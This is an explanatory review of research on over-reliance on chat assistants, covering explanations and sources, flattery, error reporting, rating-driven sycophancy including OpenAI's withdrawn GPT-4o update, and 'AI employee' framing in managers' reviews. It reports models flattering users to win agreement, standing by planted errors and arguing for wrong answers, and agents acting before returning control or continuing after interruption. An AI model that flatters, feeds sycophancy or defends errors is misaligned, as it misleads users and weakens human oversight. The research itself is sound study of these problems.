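Chat assistants usually add something to their answers, such as an explanation or sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these additions affect whether users agree with the answer. In August 2024, they gave 308 US adults eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply that the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o and attributed to Theta, a fictitious system that Chen and colleagues later reused. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Of each four, one had an explanation, one had three clickable sources, one had both and one had neither. Participants could open the sources but could not search the web, and they were not told which answers were right. The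 table gives the share of answers they agreed with, and the d′ and c calculated from those shares.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | +0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | +0.10 | −0.79 |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. In signal detection terms, they moved c towards "yes" by about a quarter of a standard deviation and hardly changed d′. Sources raised d′ by 0.48 without an explanation and by 0.27 with one, while c stayed nearly the same. The d′ values are low, and two are negative, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible. Even with sources, participants were right only about 52% of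 the time.

Fluent prose accounts for only a minor part of the reliance in this experiment. Chance alone would have produced 50% agreement. A bare one-sentence answer raised it to 73%, and adding an explanation raised it to 81%.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to judge. Consistent with this, when Theta's answer was wrong and had no sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask a further question if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was one.

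Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Some of that difference may arise because people open sources when they are already suspicious. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, unlike some links that chat assistants supply.

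Three of the twelve wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes", then gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants accepted 70% of the contradictory wrong answers and 83% of the consistent ones. With only three such questions, something else about them may have made people doubtful, but Chen and colleagues added contradictions deliberately and found a larger drop in acceptance.

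### Confidence and flattery

Language models also copy the manner of experts, and Ibrahim and colleagues give citations, orderly structure and an assertive tone as examples. Much of the evidence that confident wording increases reliance comes from experiments that made the wording less confident. Kim and colleagues note that only some forms of uncertainty information helped people rely on the right answers.

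Jones and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify the tactics in 3,563 conversations from their experiments. When GPT-4.5 or its successor GPT-5 flattered someone who disagreed with it, the odds that the person came to agree were about 1.8 times as high, after controlling for the other tactics. Appeals to authority did not raise the odds. The models may have flattered people because they were already starting to agree. But flattery in the model's first message also predicted agreement, even after the researchers controlled for how the person had opened the conversation.

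Flattery is hard to separate from perceived agency, because praise for a clever question means little unless it seems to come from somebody.

### Questions outside the user's knowledge

People can tell right answers from wrong ones only if they know something about the subject. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and found that participants who were 50% confident in their own answer were about as easy to persuade of a wrong answer as of a right one. At 90% confidence, a right answer had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. Nearly all of this advantage came from participants who were already correct and so resisted the wrong answer.

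In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people, across five experiments, about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose questions that hardly anyone could answer and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In another, access to AI reduced correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. When advice appeared without being requested, people declined 1% of the time, down from 35%.

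Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. When those with access to AI won ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they consulted it 4.9 times in six questions instead of 5.4, and got 17% of their answers right instead of 10%.

This may have been sensible delegation. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot have been, because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants did not know that. A right answer won as much as a wrong answer lost, so answering was worthwhile on average whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. More advanced models, including GPT-5.5, often got most of these questions right, and someone who expected the same of Step 3.5 Flash had a good reason to answer. The experiments are better evidence that people who know nothing about a subject cannot discover that they are overestimating an assistant.

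### The effort of checking

A user who could work out or look up the answer may still not bother. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica report, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes two further tests, one that limited participants to 30 seconds per puzzle and one that paid them for performance. Faulty advice lowered accuracy in both. If people accepted wrong answers only to save effort, paying them should have largely stopped it, unless the payments were too small to justify the effort.

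In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for behavioural signs of over-reliance. They recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. They planted errors in GPT-4's output and measured how much those errors affected the finished work.

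In the trip-planning task, over-reliant users pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Less reliant users pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes edited what they had pasted, and tended to read the task carefully before turning to GPT-4. In the ranking task, some over-reliant users went back to GPT-4's list for each item, while others read it once and finished on their own. When summarising the article, over-reliant users scrolled to prominent parts of the page and pasted long passages, while others made small edits in particular places. A few people hesitated for a long time, questioned GPT-4 about the task and then accepted its answer anyway. GPT-4 had been instructed to stand by its errors, so questioning it didn't help people catch them.

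These signs could one day let an interface intervene only when a user seems to need it, but some of them nearly restate the result, since anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes its errors. Some patterns also came from very small groups. The group that hesitated had nine people.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly found that people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and made less use of the underlying evidence (−0.29).

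Checking an answer can seem pointless when it comes from the organisation that makes the rules. A passenger who asks an airline's chatbot about a refund has good reason to expect a correct answer, whether or not the chatbot seems like an agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

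Blanchard and colleagues found little direct research on advisers of this kind. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and note that researchers usually measure only reliance. Of the 18 studies in their table, two examine doubt and six examine checking. So when a user accepts a wrong answer, we seldom know whether they never doubted it, doubted it but did not check, or checked and missed the error.

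### Separating perceived agency from the rest

An experimenter could test whether an impression of agency adds anything to these causes by keeping the text the same and changing only the apparent speaker. Some people would read an answer from a named assistant in a chat window, and others would read the same words in a panel above search results. Both groups would have to know that the same AI system wrote the answer, or they might expect different levels of accuracy. The experimenter could also keep the speaker the same and add an explanation or make the wording more confident. Combining both changes in one experiment would show which matters more, and whether an explanation is more persuasive when somebody seems to be giving it.

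Such an experiment would need about 1,100 judgements of wrong answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 80% in the share of wrong answers that users accept. Chen and colleagues had about 600 for each of their videos.

Kim and colleagues' experiment covers cases where the speaker stays the same. For cases where the speaker changes, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) has a useful design, in which financial advice written in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community appears with the correct label, a wrong label or none. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) also combined styles with labels. Without labels, people were about equally willing to rely on expert-style and AI-style advice, and labels did not reliably change this. But participants only said what they intended to do, and changing "AI" to "expert" alters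 how knowledgeable the source seems as well as what kind of thing it is.

Jones and colleagues measured how often students switched to an assistant's answer. In their third experiment, some students had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line message from "the LLM Assistant" giving the answer. On the last question, where the assistant was always wrong, 42% of the students who had a conversation switched to its answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the message. The chat format may not explain all of this large difference, because the conversation also contained arguments, which the message did not. A third group that read the same arguments on an ordinary page would have shown how much of the difference was due to the chat.

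In the fourth experiment, participants received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, without being told which. GPT-5 persuaded them in 83% of all conversations, and human advisers did in 65%, so the advisers who were certainly agents were less persuasive. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. These differences could explain its advantage.

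Of the people with a human adviser, 53% thought it was an AI. On the last question, the adviser persuaded 51% of them and 47% of those who thought it was a person. Both groups read messages written by humans, so this comparison comes fairly close to changing only who the adviser appeared to be. The similar rates are evidence against a large effect of believing that one is talking to a person. However, these beliefs were not randomly assigned, the groups were small, and people can think an adviser is an AI and still see it as an agent.

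### When errors become rare

Half of the answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment were wrong, as were nearly all of those in Marcoccia and colleagues'. Assistants do much better on most everyday questions, so the habits that failed in these experiments may work well elsewhere. Kim and colleagues' participants rejected more answers, both wrong and right, when they had sources alone than when they also had an explanation. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one, and people's habits stay the same, sources alone are better only for an assistant that is right less than about 57% of the time. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, people would be right 71% of the time with sources alone and 77% with sources and an explanation, compared with 95% if they accepted every answer.

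Checking also finds fewer errors when an assistant is more accurate. In that experiment, people spent about a minute longer on a question when they opened a source. If a one-minute check caught every error, a user would find one about every five minutes of checking with an assistant that was right 80% of the time, and about every 50 minutes with one that was right 98% of the time.

The errors that remain are likely to be harder to spot, because obvious ones are the easiest for developers to find and remove. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all answered incorrectly when Marcoccia and colleagues asked about the vehicle a character drives in the film *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and few users would know the answer either. Better models may also defend their errors better. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to argue for wrong answers, it gave up in 4.6% of conversations on the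 questions they later used with GPT-5. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, though its assigned answer was right in some of them.

Users are also more likely to accept an assistant's wrong answer if its earlier answers were right. In the fourth experiment, half of GPT-5's final answers were wrong. People switched to its final answer 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, and 55% of the time if it had been right in two.

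Suppose an assistant improves from 100 wrong answers in every 1,000 to 20, but its users become less watchful and accept 95% of wrong answers instead of 60%. They will then accept 19 wrong answers in every 1,000 instead of 60. They are better off overall unless the remaining errors do more than three times as much harm on average as the earlier ones.

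## Do users report fewer errors when the assistant seems like an agent?

Users may report fewer errors when an assistant seems like an agent, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Several studies count how often people give feedback on chat assistants, but they don't test whether seeing the assistant as an agent affects this. The experiments on politeness, forgiveness, blame and flattery measured ratings, trust or judgements about imagined cases rather than error reports, and often used older computers, robots or scripted bots. The closest evidence on real behaviour is in *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022), where customers who called a phone company's chatbot by its name were about as likely as others to rate it.

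### From noticing to telling

Suppose the user who asked about Port Royal later comes across a company that runs dives there. The assistant's maker can learn of the mistake only if the user notices it, thinks it worth raising, decides who or what is at fault, and tells someone who can act on it. Some users drop out at each step. If a fifth of users notice an error, half of those think it worth raising, half of those blame the assistant and not their own question, and a fifth of those tell its maker, the maker hears from one user in a hundred.

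Perceiving an agent could make some of these steps easier and others harder.

| Step | How it could help | How it could hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the error | The user wonders what the speaker has left out | The user finds false statements more credible in conversation |
| Judging it worth raising | The user expects the assistant to understand a correction | The user makes allowances, or does not want to be rude |
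| Deciding who is at fault | The user is angry and holds the assistant responsible | The user thinks the assistant too clever to be wrong and blames the question |
| Telling someone | The user objects in the chat, as in any conversation | The user tells the assistant and feels no need to tell its maker |

The share of errors that users report is the product of the rates at each step, such as noticing an error and then choosing to report it, so a study of one step cannot settle the overall effect. If users noticed half as many errors but were twice as likely to report each one they noticed, the number of reports would stay the same.

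### How often do users say anything?

Google's programmers have an internal assistant called Cider Chat, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed how 372 of them used it between March and May 2025. The programmers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

Their next messages contained much more feedback. Nam and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify the tone of these messages, which labelled about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive. One programmer wrote "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" The researchers had expected people to treat the assistant as a partner and so to give it feedback in words. But people may also complain in the chat because doing so can get them better code, whereas clicking thumbs-down does not help them. The study cannot separate these two reasons because it did not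 include a non-conversational tool for comparison.

*WildFeedback* (2024) reports a similar imbalance in 148,715 conversations between members of the public and OpenAI's GPT models. Users expressed dissatisfaction in about 9% of them and satisfaction in about 4%. The dissatisfaction included complaints about style and missing detail as well as factual errors, so the 9% figure is not the rate at which users reported errors.

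Many people have used the rating buttons at some point, though few answers get a rating. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 users, of whom 400 had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and 152 had written a comment. Of 78 people who explained why they had not given feedback, 27 had not known they could.

Crolic and colleagues' data allow a rough test of whether treating a chatbot as a person affects feedback. They cover 461,689 customer-service sessions between September 2016 and August 2017. The chatbot was much simpler than today's assistants, but it had a name, a cartoon face and a profile page listing its likes and dislikes. Customers could give it one to five stars at the end, and 7.5% did. The researchers took customers' use of its name as a sign that they were treating it like a person. After they controlled for factors such as session length and subject, each use of the name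 changed the chance of a rating by between roughly −0.5 and +1 percentage points.

That rules out a large effect on ratings, but the share of sessions that customers rated could still have changed by about a tenth. It is weaker evidence about error reports, since many customers who give stars have no error to report. Typing a name shown on the screen is also weak evidence that someone perceives an agent.

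### Politeness

Reeves and Nass (1996) pointed out that if they phoned readers to ask about their book, most would say it was fine, but might be less kind if someone else called. They argued that people extend the same courtesy to computers. In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested this with 30 people who worked with a text-based computer and then evaluated it. Some answered on the same computer, some on an identical one and some on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it higher. The paper group, which the 1994 version of the experiment lacked, is useful because people have no reason to suspect that a sheet of paper is connected to the computer.

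A chat assistant's rating buttons are in the same window as the assistant, so its users are like the people who answered on the same computer. If users are similarly polite, they will rate the assistant too favorably and would complain more on a separate form. But each group in that comparison had only about ten people, and Heyselaar found no politeness effect in a much larger repeat of the 1994 version. A direct test would have some people rate a chat assistant in its own chat and others rate it on an unconnected page.

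Other researchers have found that people treat computers less politely than they treat humans. In an experiment by Aharoni and Fridlund (2006), participants deferred more to an interviewer, and tried harder to please it, when they thought it was human than when they thought it was a computer. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz also use an experiment with text conversations to challenge the idea that people behave the same way towards computers and humans. Users could still become more polite as an assistant seems more like a person.

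Users do not seem to hold back much in real chats. Among Google's programmers, negative remarks outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. Politeness may still have stopped some people from complaining, and professional programmers may be blunter with software than other users. But anyone who claims that users are too polite to criticise a chat assistant has to explain why so much of their feedback is criticism.

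### Forgiveness and anger

Someone who notices an error may excuse it. In *Almost human*, De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and made the advice gradually less reliable. Across three experiments, trust held up better when the adviser was more humanlike. The researchers call this resistance to losing trust "trust resilience". The difference between advisers was larger when people were more uncertain, and it largely disappeared when the advisers tried to repair trust as a person would.

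In a later replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) had 60 people guess the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. As the advice went from always right to always wrong, trust fell at different rates for different advisers, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them.

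In other circumstances, people judge humanlike chatbots more harshly. In one of Crolic and colleagues' experiments, 197 people imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. For half of them, the story also included a late delivery and a frustrating call to customer service. All of them then used a scripted chatbot, which was either "Jamie", with a face and first-person speech, or "the Automated Customer Service Center". The table shows their average satisfaction out of five.

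| | "Jamie" | "Automated Customer Service Center" |
|---|---|---|
| Story meant to cause anger | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| Neutral story | 3.44 | 3.16 |

The difference in the first row was statistically significant, but the difference in the second could easily be due to chance. In further experiments, angry people also thought less of the company when the chatbot was humanlike, unless the chatbot solved their problem. This effect disappeared when people expected little of the chatbot from the start.

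Expectations can explain both forgiveness and anger. A humanlike manner makes people expect a chatbot to be more capable. When they cannot be sure that its advice is wrong, they may give it the benefit of the doubt, as they would a colleague with a good record. When it plainly fails at something they need, their higher expectations leave them more disappointed. According to INSEAD Knowledge, failure by an AI system with more apparent agency also feels more like a betrayal. The two sets of results are compatible because De Visser's participants received advice that worsened gradually, whereas Crolic's had a broken camera and a trip coming up.

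If this explanation is right, users who perceive an agent will be slower to report subtle errors and may complain more about obvious failures. That would not help developers much, since they can usually find obvious failures themselves. But anger does not always lead to a complaint. In the phone company's data, customers who used more angry words were very slightly less likely to leave a rating.

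### Whose fault was it?

An angry user may blame the assistant, the company or themselves. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) asked 180 people in early 2022, before ChatGPT, about incidents such as a photo program labelling pictures of Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility among the AI system, its programmer, the company and the government, giving the AI system 8% and the company 35% on average. For each extra point of mind participants perceived in the AI system on a seven-point scale, its share was about four percentage points higher and the company's about three points lower.

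Joo then tested cause and effect by describing an AI system as a tall 30-year-old who likes coffee and has a dog. Among 163 people, the description raised the AI system's fault rating from 2.36 to 3.03 out of seven. The company's rating did not fall; it was 6.04 with the description and 5.63 without it, a difference that could be chance. In a third study, 101 people again divided up 100%. When the AI system had a name and a personality, its share was 10% and the company's was 23%, compared with 6% and 29% when it did not. Both differences only just passed a one-tailed test, a lenient standard.

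When shares of blame have to add up to 100%, any extra blame for the AI system must reduce someone else's share. The company's smaller share is poor evidence that people excused it, and they did not excuse it when they could assign each party as much blame as they liked. A user who is angry with an assistant may be just as willing to complain to its maker. These people were also judging obvious wrongs in stories and had not received a bad answer themselves.

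Participants in another experiment did suffer a small loss, earning less from a money game than the researchers had led them to expect. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) had 48 people in Japan play the game with a woman, a small robot and a computer. All three partners made the same mix of choices in random order. Players who thought the robot was more intelligent were less inclined to see the robot, rather than themselves, as the cause of the loss. Players who thought it had more feeling held it more responsible. Neither pattern appeared with the computer.

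The finding about intelligence may matter most for error reporting. A user who considers an assistant highly intelligent may blame a bad answer on their own wording, rephrase the question, and report nothing. But this is an inference from correlations among 48 people who played a game with a robot, and the game was designed to leave the cause of the low earnings unclear.

### What ratings teach a model

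Developers use feedback to change their models as well as to find faults. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt and OpenAI rates them with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI also tests new models on a small number of users and compares their thumbs ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they use the model.

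A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, whether or not it was right. Suppose that 10,000 people receive a wrong answer and 500 notice. If 1% of those who don't notice give it a thumbs-up and 10% of those who do notice give it a thumbs-down, it gets 95 favourable ratings and 50 unfavourable ones. A developer would see 66% approval for a wrong answer. If politeness halved the number of complaints, approval would rise to 79%. If twice as many people noticed the error, approval would fall to 47%. (These rates are invented.)

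Users' written replies are more common than ratings and can explain what went wrong, but they can't easily replace them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes the replies as useful for understanding users but a noisy training signal.

### Why pleasing answers get good ratings

People also rate an answer more highly when it takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this effect of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel. They then read a reply, prepared with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, that supported or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o,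 which had instructions to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

The table shows how many points higher participants rated the supportive replies, on scales of about seven points. Performance trust is the belief that the adviser is capable, and moral trust is the belief that it has integrity.

| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, author's label varied | Real conflict |
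|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants who received support also became one to two points more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to apologise or make amends. Training a model on their quality ratings would teach it to agree with people.

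These ratings are less informative about errors. Cheng and colleagues compared supportive replies with critical ones and included no neutral reply, so part of the gap may come from people's dislike of criticism. A Reddit verdict is an opinion, and nobody established who was in the wrong in the real conflicts, so participants may sometimes have given high ratings to a fair judgement.

The experiments also tested a humanlike manner separately from agreement. A warm, informal tone had no reliable overall effect on any of the four ratings. However, participants rated the same words 0.64 points higher for quality and 1.09 points higher for moral trust when the researchers said that a person had written them than when they said an AI system had. This is consistent with people judging other people more generously, but chat users know that they are rating a program. The result on tone is therefore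 more relevant to them, and it gives no sign that a friendlier manner alone improves ratings.

Real ratings show a related pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had submitted with feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Claude might, for instance, confirm a story of persecution or script personal messages for the user to send. In a wider analysis of Claude conversations, some users who had sent such messages later regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me". A rating given at the time cannot include that regret. People also choose whether to submit feedback, so those who stay silent may feel differently.

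### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, alongside changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. Because several things changed at once, this account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

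The small number of users who tried the GPT‑4o update before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go by the users' reactions. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

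User feedback also helped alert OpenAI over that weekend. People can recognise excessive praise without specialist knowledge, and it appeared in many conversations at once. Only a few people would ask about diving at Port Royal, and most of them would not recognise a wrong answer.

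## Does presenting AI as a colleague weaken checks on its work?

Presenting an AI system as a colleague may weaken checks on its work in some organisations, but in a large experiment with managers it made no clear difference overall. Only managers whose employers already list AI systems on the organisation chart found fewer errors when an "AI employee" had supposedly written the documents. People also miss errors and approve dangerous actions when nobody has called the system a colleague. On the other hand, someone who thinks of an AI system as a passive tool may not watch for things it does on its own initiative.

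### From answers to drafts and actions

The user who asks about Port Royal gets an answer and decides what to do with it. In many workplaces, an AI system now does more of the job, such as drafting a budget or changing a program's code, and a person approves the result. Software companies call systems that carry out a series of steps on their own "AI agents", whether or not the systems have goals. According to ISPR's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026), Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released tools for managing teams of AI agents between April and early July 2026, and they advertise many of these agents as digital colleagues.

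*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary finance system called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and recommends whether to pay. It can request missing documents from a supplier on its own, but only a human manager can release the money. The manager works from Heath Ledger's summary and may never see a problem that the summary leaves out.

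*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists several ways people lose the chance to step in. An early error can affect many later steps before anyone sees it. The system may return control only after it has taken a consequential action, or carry on after the user has tried to interrupt it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to supervise the system while also using it to do their own work, and that it often produces more information while it works than they can follow.

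### Whose mistake is it?

In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles uses the example of a spreadsheet to explain why a job title might matter. Wiles says people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet usually assume they made it themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually decide that Steve made it. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes an organisation from the researchers' interviews that has an AI agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

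Psychologists have found that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. If a manager feels that an error would be the fault of "Kevin", an AI presented as a colleague, the manager has less reason to look for it. But Kevin can't be held accountable, because nobody can discipline it or withhold a bonus from it.

The problem with this explanation is that a human name on a document should weaken checks just as much, since managers could equally think of a human subordinate's mistakes as the subordinate's own. Wiles also suggests that managers check less because they assume their organisation would not have given them a bad AI employee. That is a belief about the system's reliability, and a manager could hold it while still feeling fully responsible.

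### The ALEX-3 experiment

Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance in January 2026. (Their draft gives the year as 2025, but the trial registry lists 2026.) Of those surveyed, 857 completed the experiment that followed, and 813 passed an attention check. Participants had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budgets in which the researchers had planted errors.

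Managers in the same field all received the same documents, with one of three accounts of who had written them. Some read that they had used an AI tool to produce the drafts. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the organisation chart. The rest read that the author was Alex, a human employee who also reported to them.

The researchers found no statistically significant average effect on any primary outcome. They scored error detection with F1, which combines the share of planted errors a manager flagged with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. Managers averaged 48 out of 100 with the tool label and almost exactly the same with the AI-employee label. The margin of error is about four points either way, so a large average effect is unlikely.

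The results were different for the 23% of managers surveyed who said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. The table shows how many points each result changed when the label was "AI employee" instead of "AI tool".

| | All managers | No AI agents on chart | AI agents on chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-detection score | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Managers who asked for further review | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
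| Responsibility that managers gave themselves | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Responsibility that managers gave the AI system | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

In organisations with AI agents on the organisation chart, managers' error-detection score was 44 when the AI was labelled a tool and 6.9 points lower, a drop of about 16%, when it was labelled an employee. The share of planted errors they flagged fell from 37% to about 30%, while the share of managers who asked for another reviewer rose from 50% to 72%, a relative increase of 44%. These figures come from a draft dated March 2026. HCAMag gives the same 16% in its description of a version published in July.

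The human label did not have these effects. In the same organisations, managers who thought Alex had written the documents scored about five points higher than those with the tool label, though the difference could be due to chance. So the managers did not treat ALEX-3 as just another subordinate, and the story about Steve cannot be the whole explanation. Wiles and colleagues conclude that an AI employee is a category of its own, which gets some of the responsibility a person would get but not the same scrutiny.

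The managers did not seem to think that ALEX-3's work was especially good either, since the label did not make them more confident in signing it off. Wiles suggests that they felt it was "already not my job" and passed it on. But asking for another reviewer was often sensible. The researchers rewarded managers who asked for one after catching fewer than half of the errors, and penalised those who asked after catching more. In organisations with AI agents on the chart, the AI-employee label made managers check less well, but it also made them more likely to ask for help when they needed it, and raised the share who made the right choice under these rules by about 17 points.

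### How much can the subgroup show?

Chance alone would produce a difference in error detection this large between the two kinds of organisation about three times in 100, and a difference in requests for review this large about four times in 1,000. The evidence about responsibility is weaker, since chance would produce a difference that large six or seven times in 100. These results are reasonable grounds for taking the effect seriously, especially as the human label did not produce the same pattern.

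However, the subgroup is small. If it made up 23% of the 813 managers, it had about 190 people, or about 60 per label. The margin of error on the 6.9-point fall is six to seven points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice as large. Small studies also tend to overestimate effects that only just reach statistical significance, because smaller estimates would not have reached it. If the true fall is half as large, a study would need about seven times as many of these managers to detect it reliably.

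It also matters whether the researchers chose this comparison before they saw the data. Bedard (2026) registered the experiment in advance in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, listing error detection and requests for review among the outcomes. The public part of the registration does not mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is private. Wiles and colleagues do give a theoretical reason for the comparison, arguing that "AI employee" is an empty phrase unless an organisation has given it some formal meaning. They also tested whether daily AI use, the technology industry or firm size could explain the pattern, and found that none did.

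The researchers randomly assigned the labels but could not randomly assign managers to organisations. Managers with AI agents on the chart were more often in junior management roles, and even with the tool label they found fewer errors and took less responsibility than other managers. They were also more likely to say that their organisation encourages AI use and twice as likely to say that it discourages it (18% against 9%). Some large firms may do both in different departments, and some of these managers may have agreed with whatever the survey asked. Adding an AI agent to an ordinary firm's chart might therefore affect its managers differently.

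The labels also differed in more than job title. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had produced the drafts with it themselves, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and had produced the drafts for them. People have good reason to check a new tool more carefully. Familiarity alone is an unlikely explanation, because Alex the human had also been on the team for six months and managers did not check Alex's work less well. But a cleaner test would keep the length of service the same and vary only the role.

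None of this measures whether managers perceived ALEX-3 as an agent. They may have thought of it as ordinary software with an official job, much as people hold a department responsible for a decision without imagining that it has a mind. If so, presenting AI as a colleague can affect oversight without triggering agency detection.

### What the press reported

Much of the coverage left out the average result. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* that people who thought an AI employee had written the document found fewer errors, but did not mention that this held only in a subgroup. Rogelberg also wrote that the AI-employee group was more worried about losing their jobs to AI, but in the March draft the label had no detectable effect on that worry. Managers whose leaders spoke of AI as a teammate or employee were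 more worried, but that is a correlation between survey answers.

The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) describes an experiment "involving dozens of companies with AI employees", although most of the managers came from organisations with no AI agents on their organisation charts. Even the summary of the researchers' own Harvard Business Review article, which Bubbles reproduces, lists lower review quality and "unnecessary escalation" as general effects, although the draft's figures suggest that the extra requests for review were mostly justified.

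Krass and HCAMag both report that the label made little difference to most managers. Both also say managers checked a human's work most carefully, but in the full sample, average scores for the human and tool labels differed by only a tenth of a point.

### Reviewing finished work and approving each step

Checks on an AI system's work often fail even when nobody has presented it as an employee. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

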